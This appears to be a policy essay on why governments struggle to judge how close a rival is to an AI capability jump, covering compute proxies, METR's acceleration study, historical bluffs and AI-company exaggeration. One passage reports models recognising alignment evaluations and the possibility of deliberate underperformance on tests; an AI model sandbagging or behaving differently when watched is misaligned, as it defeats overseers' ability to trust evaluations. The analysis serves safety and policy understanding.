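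This supports better defences, and perhaps limits on publishing weights. It gives much less support to a preventive strike, which would not remove models that people have already downloaded. A government considering a strike would want to know whether China was about to gain an irreversible lead. The public estimates of 2026 give no sign that it was, but they do not rule it out, because they all measure models that Chinese companies chose to show.

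## Why outsiders cannot easily tell how close a rival is to a jump in AI capability

A capability jump is a rise in what an AI system can do that is large and fast enough to change the balance between states. Public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare released models, but a government worried about a jump needs to know about a rival's unreleased models and how quickly the rival's research is speeding up. It usually has to infer both from observables, the features of the rival's project that an outsider can detect.

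### What an outsider can observe

**Chip purchases.** Few companies make advanced AI chips, so trade records and company accounts give a rough count of who has them. Analysts can use that count to estimate the most training a country could do. The count is least reliable when buyers hide their purchases, as with chips smuggled into China, and it misses computers rented abroad. It also doesn't show whether the chips are used to train a new model, run small experiments or answer customers' questions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their compute among such uses, because the public has no other way to find out.

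Satellite images can show what a rival's data centre might be able to do, but not what it is doing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the largest data centres are hard to hide underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. Photographs show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, often long before the computers are running. When American analysts measured the floor space of Soviet bomber and missile factories, they likewise learned what the factories might produce, not what they were producing.

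**Power use.** Electricity use shows whether a data centre is running, and heavy use at an unexplained site could reveal chips that nobody had counted. A single training run is much harder to pick out. DeepSeek got about 340 trillion operations a second from each of its H800 chips. At that speed, 34,000 chips would take about 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly 30 times the number used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would need about 48 megawatts. A company with a one-gigawatt site could supply that with about 5% of its power, and outsiders could easily mistake the change for a rise in customer demand.

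Job advertisements and staff lists show which skills a laboratory wants, and the disappearance of a group of well-known researchers from public view would be a warning. In 1943 the British were reassured about Germany's atomic bomb programme partly because Werner Heisenberg was easy to track. Staff numbers will become less useful as AI does more of the research, since a laboratory could then expand its research effort without hiring anyone.

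DeepSeek published its efficient designs months before they alarmed investors, so a careful reader could have known about them in advance. But companies choose what to publish, and may already have better methods by the time they do. A halt in publication can also be informative. David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The same clue would mean little today, because AI companies routinely keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

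**Released models** are the best evidence of what a rival can do, because anyone can test them. They show only the minimum, since the developer may have a better model that it hasn't released. Testing is also becoming more difficult. In November 2026, the testing organisation METR concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

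A spy or hacker could obtain internal test results, research plans or the model itself, none of which a satellite can photograph. In AI Frontiers, Arnold says he thinks espionage favours China, because security at American laboratories is lax and leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. American analysts can partly make up for this by studying the many Chinese models that anyone can download. Analysts on either side would still have to interpret any stolen documents, and the people who wrote them may be unsure what their own models can do.

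Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on observing compute, chips and data centres. He would add new algorithms, new model architectures and better ways of learning from data. Any of these could matter as much as a new data centre, but they can exist as a few files on a laboratory's computers.

### Why compute is a weak guide

Compute is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Analysts favor it as a measure because they can estimate it from chips, power and time. But a developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

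Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic progress makes training about six times as efficient each year. A developer can therefore reach a given level of capability with about a sixth of the compute it would have needed a year earlier. If a project uses *C* operations and its methods are *t* years ahead of its rival's, it performs as if it had used

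*C* × 6ᵗ

operations with the rival's methods.

Suppose two projects each use 10²⁶ operations, but one has methods a year ahead and so performs as if it had used 6 × 10²⁶. From outside, the two look identical because they run the same number of chips for the same time. At that rate, a secret lead of six months is worth about 2.4 times as much compute (6^0.5). The project that is a year ahead could also stay small, matching its rival with only 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

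The sixfold figure is uncertain, and the rate could change. The table shows what a secret head start would be worth if efficiency grew fourfold a year, which is close to Amodei's estimate of how fast costs fall, or if the sixfold pace doubled, so that two years of progress fitted into one:

| Head start in methods | Fourfold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixfold pace doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
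| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 6 times | 36 times |

These multipliers measure effective compute, and a model trained with six times as much is better but not six times as good at everything. The calculation also assumes steady progress, but a single discovery might bring a year's improvement at once.

Even the compute figures that outsiders rely on may be wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used for the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) identifies algorithmic progress as the main source of recent gains in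 capability.

Overestimating how much compute a rival used to train a model can make the rival look less dangerous. Suppose Chinese analysts believed that a Claude model was trained with 10²⁷ operations when the true figure was 10²⁶. They could still judge the model's abilities correctly by testing it. But they would underestimate the efficiency of Anthropic's methods by a factor of ten, and would fail to see how much better the next model could be if the company trained it for longer. They might also assume that no laboratory with a smaller data centre could build a comparable model.

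The same problem affects laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it improves tenfold in about 15 months, so a threshold that was strict enough in June 2026 would have to fall to a tenth of its value by autumn 2027.

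Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the year's models, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply collected in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that the company's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since a laboratory needs chips to run experiments and the AI systems that help its researchers. A very large build-up of chips is therefore still a reason to look more closely at a rival, even though the size of any one training run is a poor guide to how good the resulting model is.

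### Insiders are unsure too

The fastest route to a capability jump is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the research that produces its successors. Outsiders most want to know whether this has started, but even the laboratories have given unclear answers.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind assessed whether AI was speeding up its research and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. The following month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

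Both accounts could be true. AI might save researchers a great deal of programming time without "end-to-end" acceleration, if the whole process still waits for experiments to finish. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅敏庭, 2026), which reports on Kavukcuoglu's interview with the Financial Times, describes recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI helping to write code, design experiments and analyse results. Google also released another model, Neon, between the report and the interview, so the facts may have changed. The safety report was meant to assess risks, while the interview also promoted Google's products. A foreign analyst who had read only the October report would have concluded that nothing unusual was happening, while one who had read only the interview might have thought that the jump was under way.

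METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of how much uncertainty would remain even if a rival let outsiders into its laboratory. METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

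METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability scale and found that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

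These results make a large acceleration likely but leave its size very uncertain, even though METR had far more information than a foreign intelligence service could expect to get. The public got much less because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Even those who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.

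Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but "less than two" and "about two" give readers different impressions.

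That number matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. In early November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she writes that if the acceleration kept compounding, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Whether it would keep compounding is very uncertain, but the possibility shows why a rival government would care whether the threshold had been crossed months ago or was still ahead.

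METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, and few people were better placed to estimate it. Their surprise is a reason to be cautious about outside estimates in general.

### Models that outsiders have never tested

Laboratories often finish models months before releasing them, and may never release some. Kaplan's article included a chart with three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on the company's internal measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart two weeks earlier that included one unreleased OpenAI model.

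The charts show each model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies usually keep these figures secret because they indicate how good a laboratory's data and methods are. But the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

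Outsiders learn of some unreleased models through their achievements. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). A foreign analyst could then be certain that OpenAI had a model able to do mathematics at the highest level. But the analyst could not tell from the proof how many attempts the model had needed, how much they had cost or whether it was equally good at hacking or AI research. Mathematics may also overstate a model's general ability, because computers can check proofs, which lets models practise with reliable feedback.

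Outsiders who see only public models can miss a change in the pace of progress. From those models alone, an observer could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that including internal models makes this explanation untenable. It also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies can run their own models with perhaps 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users can. Even a model that everyone can test may therefore be more capable inside the company that made it.

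Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or do worse on purpose if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions. Developers take this possibility seriously. Google's safety report, for example, has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its tests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

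The British result concerns behaviour more than ability, and a model can detect a test without changing its answers. Testers still have to rule out that it changed them. This is easier for the developer, who can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. A foreign agency can do much the same with a model whose weights are public, but it can only send questions to most American models and read the replies. Outsiders would have an even harder task if a government or company deliberately trained a model to look weak.

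### Can deterrence work with so little visibility?

Arnold argues that MAIM depends on observation that states will not be able to carry out. He identifies four problems:

- **Poor proxies.** Chips, compute and data centres do not reliably show how close a project is to superintelligence.
- **Speed.** Progress may come in bursts, and a laboratory could make a breakthrough before its rival had a clear picture of it.
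- **Scattered development.** At least a dozen American laboratories are building advanced models, many of them at several sites, and a spy service would have to watch them all.
- **Spying that escalates.** The access needed to monitor a project is also enough to steal from it, so the target cannot tell a cautious observer from a thief. Each side then has more reason to hide its work.

Events since Arnold wrote in August 2025 have strengthened his first three points. Anthropic's low compute figures support his doubts about proxies and suggest that more laboratories than expected could afford to train a leading model. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed leaves less time for observation, although the change built up over many months, not in the "minutes, hours, or days" of the most extreme scenario he cites. There is less evidence for his fourth point. As he acknowledges,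 Washington and Moscow tolerated much spying during the Cold War, but stolen model weights could help a laboratory far more than a stolen photograph of a missile could help the thief build a better one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, makes a related criticism. Deterrence needs a red line, an act that will bring a response, and the threatening state must be able to see when its rival crosses it. Dan Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, since superintelligence might follow soon afterwards. It also predicts that AI's contribution to research will grow smoothly, so a rival could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

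Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, would catch commercial products, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. The line would also be hard to apply. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software flaws, and they may improve the model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to make the same judgements from a distance.

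Inspections could help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI calls this circular because the threat is credible only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, and it needs inspections to tell. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would look much like blackmail.

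Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, and MAIM would at least give them rules, agreed warnings and a way to begin inspections. They say most projections have automated research taking months or years, not days or weeks, to produce superintelligence, so a rival would have time to notice and respond. They also deny that red lines must be precise. The United States has suggested that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how devastating the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. If all other communication failed, a state could use an early, limited act of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

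Hendrycks and Khoja's first argument is sound, since two rivals who had never heard of MAIM could still misjudge each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did. But it shows only that MAIM did not create the problem, whereas Arnold asks whether MAIM would work. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves accept that poor visibility could plausibly push states towards "early or miscalculated escalation".

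The comparison with cyberattacks is less convincing. When an attacker shuts down a country's power grid, both the attacker and the victim know what has happened. A laboratory that gradually hands its research over to AI might not know when it had crossed a line, and its rival would know even less. Anthropic wrote its own threshold, collected its own data and invited outside experts in, yet well-informed people still disagree about whether the company has crossed that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly answer that their line is *fully* autonomous research, which would be more distinctive than a doubling of speed. A laboratory where thousands of AI systems work with almost no human direction might leave more traces in how it uses its chips and how its staff spend their time, but nobody has yet had the chance to find out.

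Sabotage meant to send a message has a similar flaw. A laboratory racing to superintelligence would understand why its training run had failed, but one building a commercial product would interpret the failure as an unprovoked attack or an ordinary fault, and would not know what it was supposed to stop doing.

MIRI's solution is to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which are easier to observe than research. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous project needs fewer chips, so a limit that was safe one year could be too high the next. backslashN makes this point about international agreements that would monitor compute, and fears that the compute needed for dangerous work may already be small enough to escape notice. A strict limit on chips could still slow a rival, but it would have to keep tightening, which would affect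 more and more ordinary businesses.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster AI race could reduce the danger of misjudgement, whereas most people who worry about this danger want development to slow down so that governments have time to understand it. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, during a long period when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close anyone is. They assume the worst, prepare for it and frighten each other. She compares this to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty, and she thinks AGI could also help to end it by giving leaders better forecasts of, for example, how a rival would react to a blockade.

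Kreps adds the condition that the race must also be fairly open, with governments able to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if companies keep their designs secret. She suggests tracking compute and energy use, among other things. She admits that openness is risky for whoever goes first, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could fall behind.

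Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, and that companies that fear losing will cut corners on safety and security. He says outside testers often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also thinks a fast race would make international crises likely because so much would change at once, and that weak security would let other states steal the most advanced systems and use them recklessly.

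An invented example shows how they disagree. If the uncertain period lasted five years and each month carried a 1% risk of a mistaken strike, the total risk would be about 45%. If the race went twice as fast and the monthly risk stayed the same, the total would fall to 26%, and Kreps would be right. But if the monthly risk rose to 3%, because governments had less time to check each report and companies took more chances, the total would be about 60%. Doubling the pace lowers the total risk only if the monthly risk less than doubles.

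One reason to expect the monthly risk to rise is that intelligence is always somewhat out of date, and reports become inaccurate sooner when a rival is moving faster. At the sixfold rate, analysts using six-month-old information would underrate a rival's methods by a factor of about 2.4. If the pace doubled, they would underrate them by a factor of 6. Openness could offset this by giving analysts more recent information, so Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed.

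So far the evidence on openness is mixed. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it did not want to help competitors, which supports the collection editors' worry that competition makes transparency less likely. But OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures in the middle of a race, and McCandlish said that disclosing compute figures had become worth the competitive disadvantage. Both companies are American and made these disclosures as part of a discussion about how to slow down.

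Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how much time is left. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty that racing could shorten. Brundage expected AI to outperform people at almost every valuable task done on a computer by the end of 2027. Progress during 2026 has been much closer to his forecast. If he is right, the dangerous period will be short even if no one races, so racing would save little time while adding to the risks he describes.

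## Bluffing, exaggeration and concealment

Much of what outsiders know about a rival's AI project depends on what the rival chooses to announce, publish or hide. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why two governments that both want to avoid war may still be unable to tell each other the truth about their strength.

War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two states dispute something worth $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values the war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. With these numbers, a settlement is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up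 to no more than 140%.

The two governments could end this disagreement by sharing what they know, but each also wants the best terms it can get. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions. A strong one may hide its strength because it plans to strike first, or because showing its weapons would help the enemy counter them. If states can make claims without giving up or risking anything, each will make whichever claim suits it best, and a sensible listener will learn nothing from it.

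A government can make itself believed with a costly signal, an action that a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to take. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public promises that a leader would suffer politically for breaking. An expensive signal is convincing only if sending it would cost a weak state more than it would gain from looking strong. Suppose that looking strong is worth 10 to any state and that a demonstration costs a strong state 3. If it would cost a weak state 15, only the strong state will stage it, so observers can believe it. If it would cost the weak state 8, both will stage it and observers cannot tell them apart. Costly signals can also be dangerous, since mobilising troops convinces a rival partly by creating a real risk of war.

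Some states cannot prove their strength without weakening themselves. In 1904 Russian leaders were confident that they could beat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed to be strong, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it. Japan attacked and won the war. An AI laboratory with a secret method would have the same difficulty, because the most convincing proof would be to show rivals how the method works.

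Honesty might not be enough to prevent a war over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, puts more weight on Fearon's other main cause of war, that states cannot always trust each other to keep a bargain. Accurate information could prevent a strike on a project that does not exist, but if the project is real, it could confirm a rival's reasons for attacking.

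### Khrushchev's missiles

Nikita Khrushchev bluffed because he knew the Soviet Union was weak. At a summit in Geneva in 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would let each side fly over the other's territory to look for signs of a surprise attack. Khrushchev refused. His son Sergei writes in *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass* that his father feared the flights would reveal Soviet weakness and tempt the Americans into a preventive strike. The Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads in 1956, and by Sergei's figures the American arsenal was about eleven times as strong. Khrushchev also wanted to spend money on housing and farming, and threats were cheaper than weapons. When he visited Britain in April 1956, he told his hosts how many warheads it would take to wipe out their island.

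The claims grew after the first Soviet test of an intercontinental missile in 1957, as *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) documents. In November 1958 Khrushchev began to claim that the missiles were in production. A year later he boasted of a stockpile large enough to wipe all probable enemies "from the face of the earth". His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, added that launch sites were easy to hide, which gave worried Americans a reason to discount searches that found nothing. Later analysis showed that the Soviets had only four launchers in mid-1961.

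At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali said that Khrushchev had decided in late 1959 to invest in missiles that would take years to develop, while cutting other forces and spending more on consumers. He had chosen to be behind for a time and needed to hide this. The historian John Prados added that the Soviets had a spy, William Whalen, who worked for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. Khrushchev could therefore learn which of his claims the Americans believed.

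By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown the Americans how few missiles Khrushchev had, and the Kennedy administration decided to let him know. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told businessmen in Virginia that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. He said that even after a surprise attack it could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could hit by striking first (Time's *Our Real Strength* printed extracts). *Kennedy Spokesman*, a reposted news report from that day, reports that he also said the Americans did not have to take "the Kremlin boasts" at face value.

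Gilpatric's speech was also only words, but Khrushchev knew the true size of his own force and could tell that the Americans were no longer guessing at it. Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's intelligence chief, later wrote that officials also briefed American allies, deliberately including some whose governments Soviet spies had penetrated, so that Moscow would hear the same thing from its own agents. In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric recalled that Kennedy had read the speech in advance. He and Kennedy wanted to show Khrushchev that the United States was ready for a confrontation over Berlin, and to win allied support for a new NATO strategy.

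Soviet leaders then claimed less. In January 1962 Malinovsky offered to assume that the two sides were equal. In May Khrushchev still said that his side was stronger, but he now counted all the "peace-loving peoples on earth" as part of it. Later that year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach the United States. Mihalka sees this as a quick way to correct the weakness the Americans had exposed. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so the speech was at most one cause of the crisis that followed. Still, a government that exposes a bluff should consider that the bluffer may try to acquire the strength it claimed.

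### Saddam's missing weapons

Khrushchev claimed weapons he did not have. Saddam Hussein's government truthfully denied having chemical and biological weapons, but his behavior left room for doubt. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer's investigators concluded he did this deliberately, mainly to deter Iran. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed chemical weapons had helped him win. After his capture, he told the FBI he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept UN inspectors out.

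Saddam Hussein also had enemies at home, where he had used chemical weapons against the Kurds and put down a large uprising in 1991. *What the Duelfer report actually says*, a blog post, quotes Duelfer's finding that Saddam wanted to look strong to deter both "internal and external threats".

Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray studied captured Iraqi records and interviews with prisoners for the US military. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), they describe a meeting at which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. When someone suggested publicly removing all doubt, he refused because he thought it might encourage Israel to attack. This account came from Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, who was a prisoner when he gave it.

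The secrecy confused Iraqis too. Many senior officers did not know until late 2002 whether their country had the weapons. After the war, some captured officials still thought there might be a hidden stock, partly because so many Western governments had believed in one. Saddam himself received unreliable reports because his subordinates were afraid to disappoint him. According to a study quoted in Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*, his scientists always told him that "the next wonder weapon was right around the corner".

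In late 2002 Saddam tried to convince the West that he had disarmed, but few people in Washington believed him. Duelfer (2010) recalls that Iraq had obstructed inspectors within weeks of their arrival in 1991 and had at first handed over only its most obvious weapons. When American intelligence learned of orders to search Iraqi military sites for chemical agents and to delete the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, analysts thought the Iraqis were hiding the evidence. Woods and his colleagues think the Iraqis were making sure that they complied with UN demands.

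Complete openness towards the inspectors would have been a credible signal that Iraq had no hidden weapons, since a government that had them could not have risked it. But it would also have revealed that weakness to Iran and to Saddam's enemies at home.

Some historians doubt that Saddam was bluffing. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who also used Iraqi records, argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that the regime feared punishment if it admitted its past violations, and that its leaders struggled to make subordinates cooperate with inspectors. The case for a deliberate bluff depends heavily on what Saddam and his associates said in captivity, when they may have wanted to make a disastrous policy look clever. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq looked guilty largely because its regime was afraid and badly organised. A rival's AI project could look suspicious for the same reasons.

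### Why AI developers might look ahead or behind

A government can gain by making its AI project look more advanced than it is. Rivals may hesitate to challenge it, and its companies will find it easier to raise money and recruit researchers. But under MAIM, a state that looks close to superintelligence invites sabotage, so it can also gain by understating its progress. In AI Frontiers, Arnold predicts that such a state might spread false information to seem less advanced, perhaps with the help of AI. This would be a rational way to protect its project, but a rival that discovered the deception would have less reason to believe later reassurances.

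Mihalka thinks that Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength when they were weak and claimed only equality when they were strong. In the late 1930s, Nazi Germany's exaggerated claims were pushing Britain to rearm, so the Germans began to suggest that they were only keeping pace. An analyst therefore cannot simply assume that a rival always boasts and discount every claim.

The same announcement can come from a leader or a laggard:

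| What outsiders hear | Why a leader might do this | Why a laggard might do this |
|---|---|---|
| "We are close to superintelligence" | It is true, and the leader wants to deter rivals or attract money | It wants to hide its weakness or attract money |
| "We are a year behind" | It wants to avoid sabotage or keep rivals relaxed | It is true, and the laggard wants more government help |
| Nothing | It is protecting a breakthrough | It has nothing to report |

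If a leader and a laggard would each make the same announcement nine times out of ten, hearing it should not change an observer's estimate of whether the speaker is ahead.

Governments also have limited control over what their companies say. Suppose the US government wanted to reassure China that no breakthrough was near, while an American company was telling investors the opposite. Chinese analysts would have to decide whether the company was exaggerating to sell shares or the government was lying to prevent an attack. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect commercial incentives to keep most breakthroughs public. But they warn that a state could use this visible commercial work to conceal a military project.

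People with something to sell may exaggerate a rival's progress as well as their own. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Within hours he issued a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America". Nvidia was then arguing for fewer restrictions on its sales to China. Huang may have believed both statements, but neither was a careful measurement of China's progress.

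### Exaggeration and concealment in 2025 and 2026

In several documented cases, AI companies have made claims that they or others later corrected. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Weil deleted the post.

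In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a far greater achievement than those claimed in the Erdős episode. An analyst who had concluded from that episode that OpenAI's models were poor at mathematics would have been wrong, and one who had learned to ignore the company's claims would have risked a false negative.

Some claims are accurate for a version of the model that the public never gets. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved more than 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. When Epoch AI tested the version released the following April, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power for its own test, and the public model was a different version, tuned for everyday use. OpenAI's figure was a better guide to what the company could do than to what its customers could do.

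**Selective results.** In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered a special version designed for conversation, which it mentioned only in small print. The downloadable version ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) later reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. If 27 models were equally good, the best score would typically be about two standard deviations above their true level by chance. A company that published only that score would mislead its readers even though the result was real.

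Choosing favourable tests does not prove that a developer intends to deceive. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro implied a much smaller American lead than official American tests did. But the company publicly admitted to a larger gap than its results implied, which suggests it was not trying to look as advanced as possible.

**Hidden chips.** Smuggling of AI chips to China is well documented. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Showing which laboratories use such chips is much harder. The same month, unnamed people told The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek was training a model on smuggled chips of Nvidia's newest generation. Nvidia called the story far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence for it. The allegation remains unproven,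 as does the claim that DeepSeek owned far more chips than its stated training cost of $5.6 million suggested.

If a laboratory has secret chips, outsiders will underestimate its computing power and probably overestimate how efficient its methods are, because it seems to be getting more from less. An American government might then conclude that export controls were useless, even though the laboratory was depending on chips obtained by evading them.

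There is no comparable public case of a government deliberately making its AI look weaker than it is. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that this has not happened, since outsiders would not know about a successful deception.

A laboratory cannot fake a strong model when it publishes the weights for anyone to download, because outsiders can run the model on secret tests, as American officials did with V4 Pro. Publishing is also costly, because competitors can copy or adapt the model without paying. The weights show how large the model is, which helps outsiders check claims about its cost, but they do not show how much data it learned from or how many earlier attempts failed.

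A computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture is hard to fake for the same reason. Both kinds of evidence expose exaggeration better than concealment. Khrushchev could not have shown the missiles he claimed to have, but a laboratory hiding a more powerful model could release an older one and pass every test.

### Why AI is easy to disguise

Vaynman and Volpe explain why some technologies are much easier to hide from inspectors than others. They consider whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely the technology is used. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, a close look also exposes military and business secrets unrelated to the agreement.

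| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles: the easiest to limit | Warships and aircraft: observers can learn a lot from a distance |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: needs close inspection, but states can usually tolerate it | Cyber weapons, drones and AI: close inspection is necessary but reveals too much |

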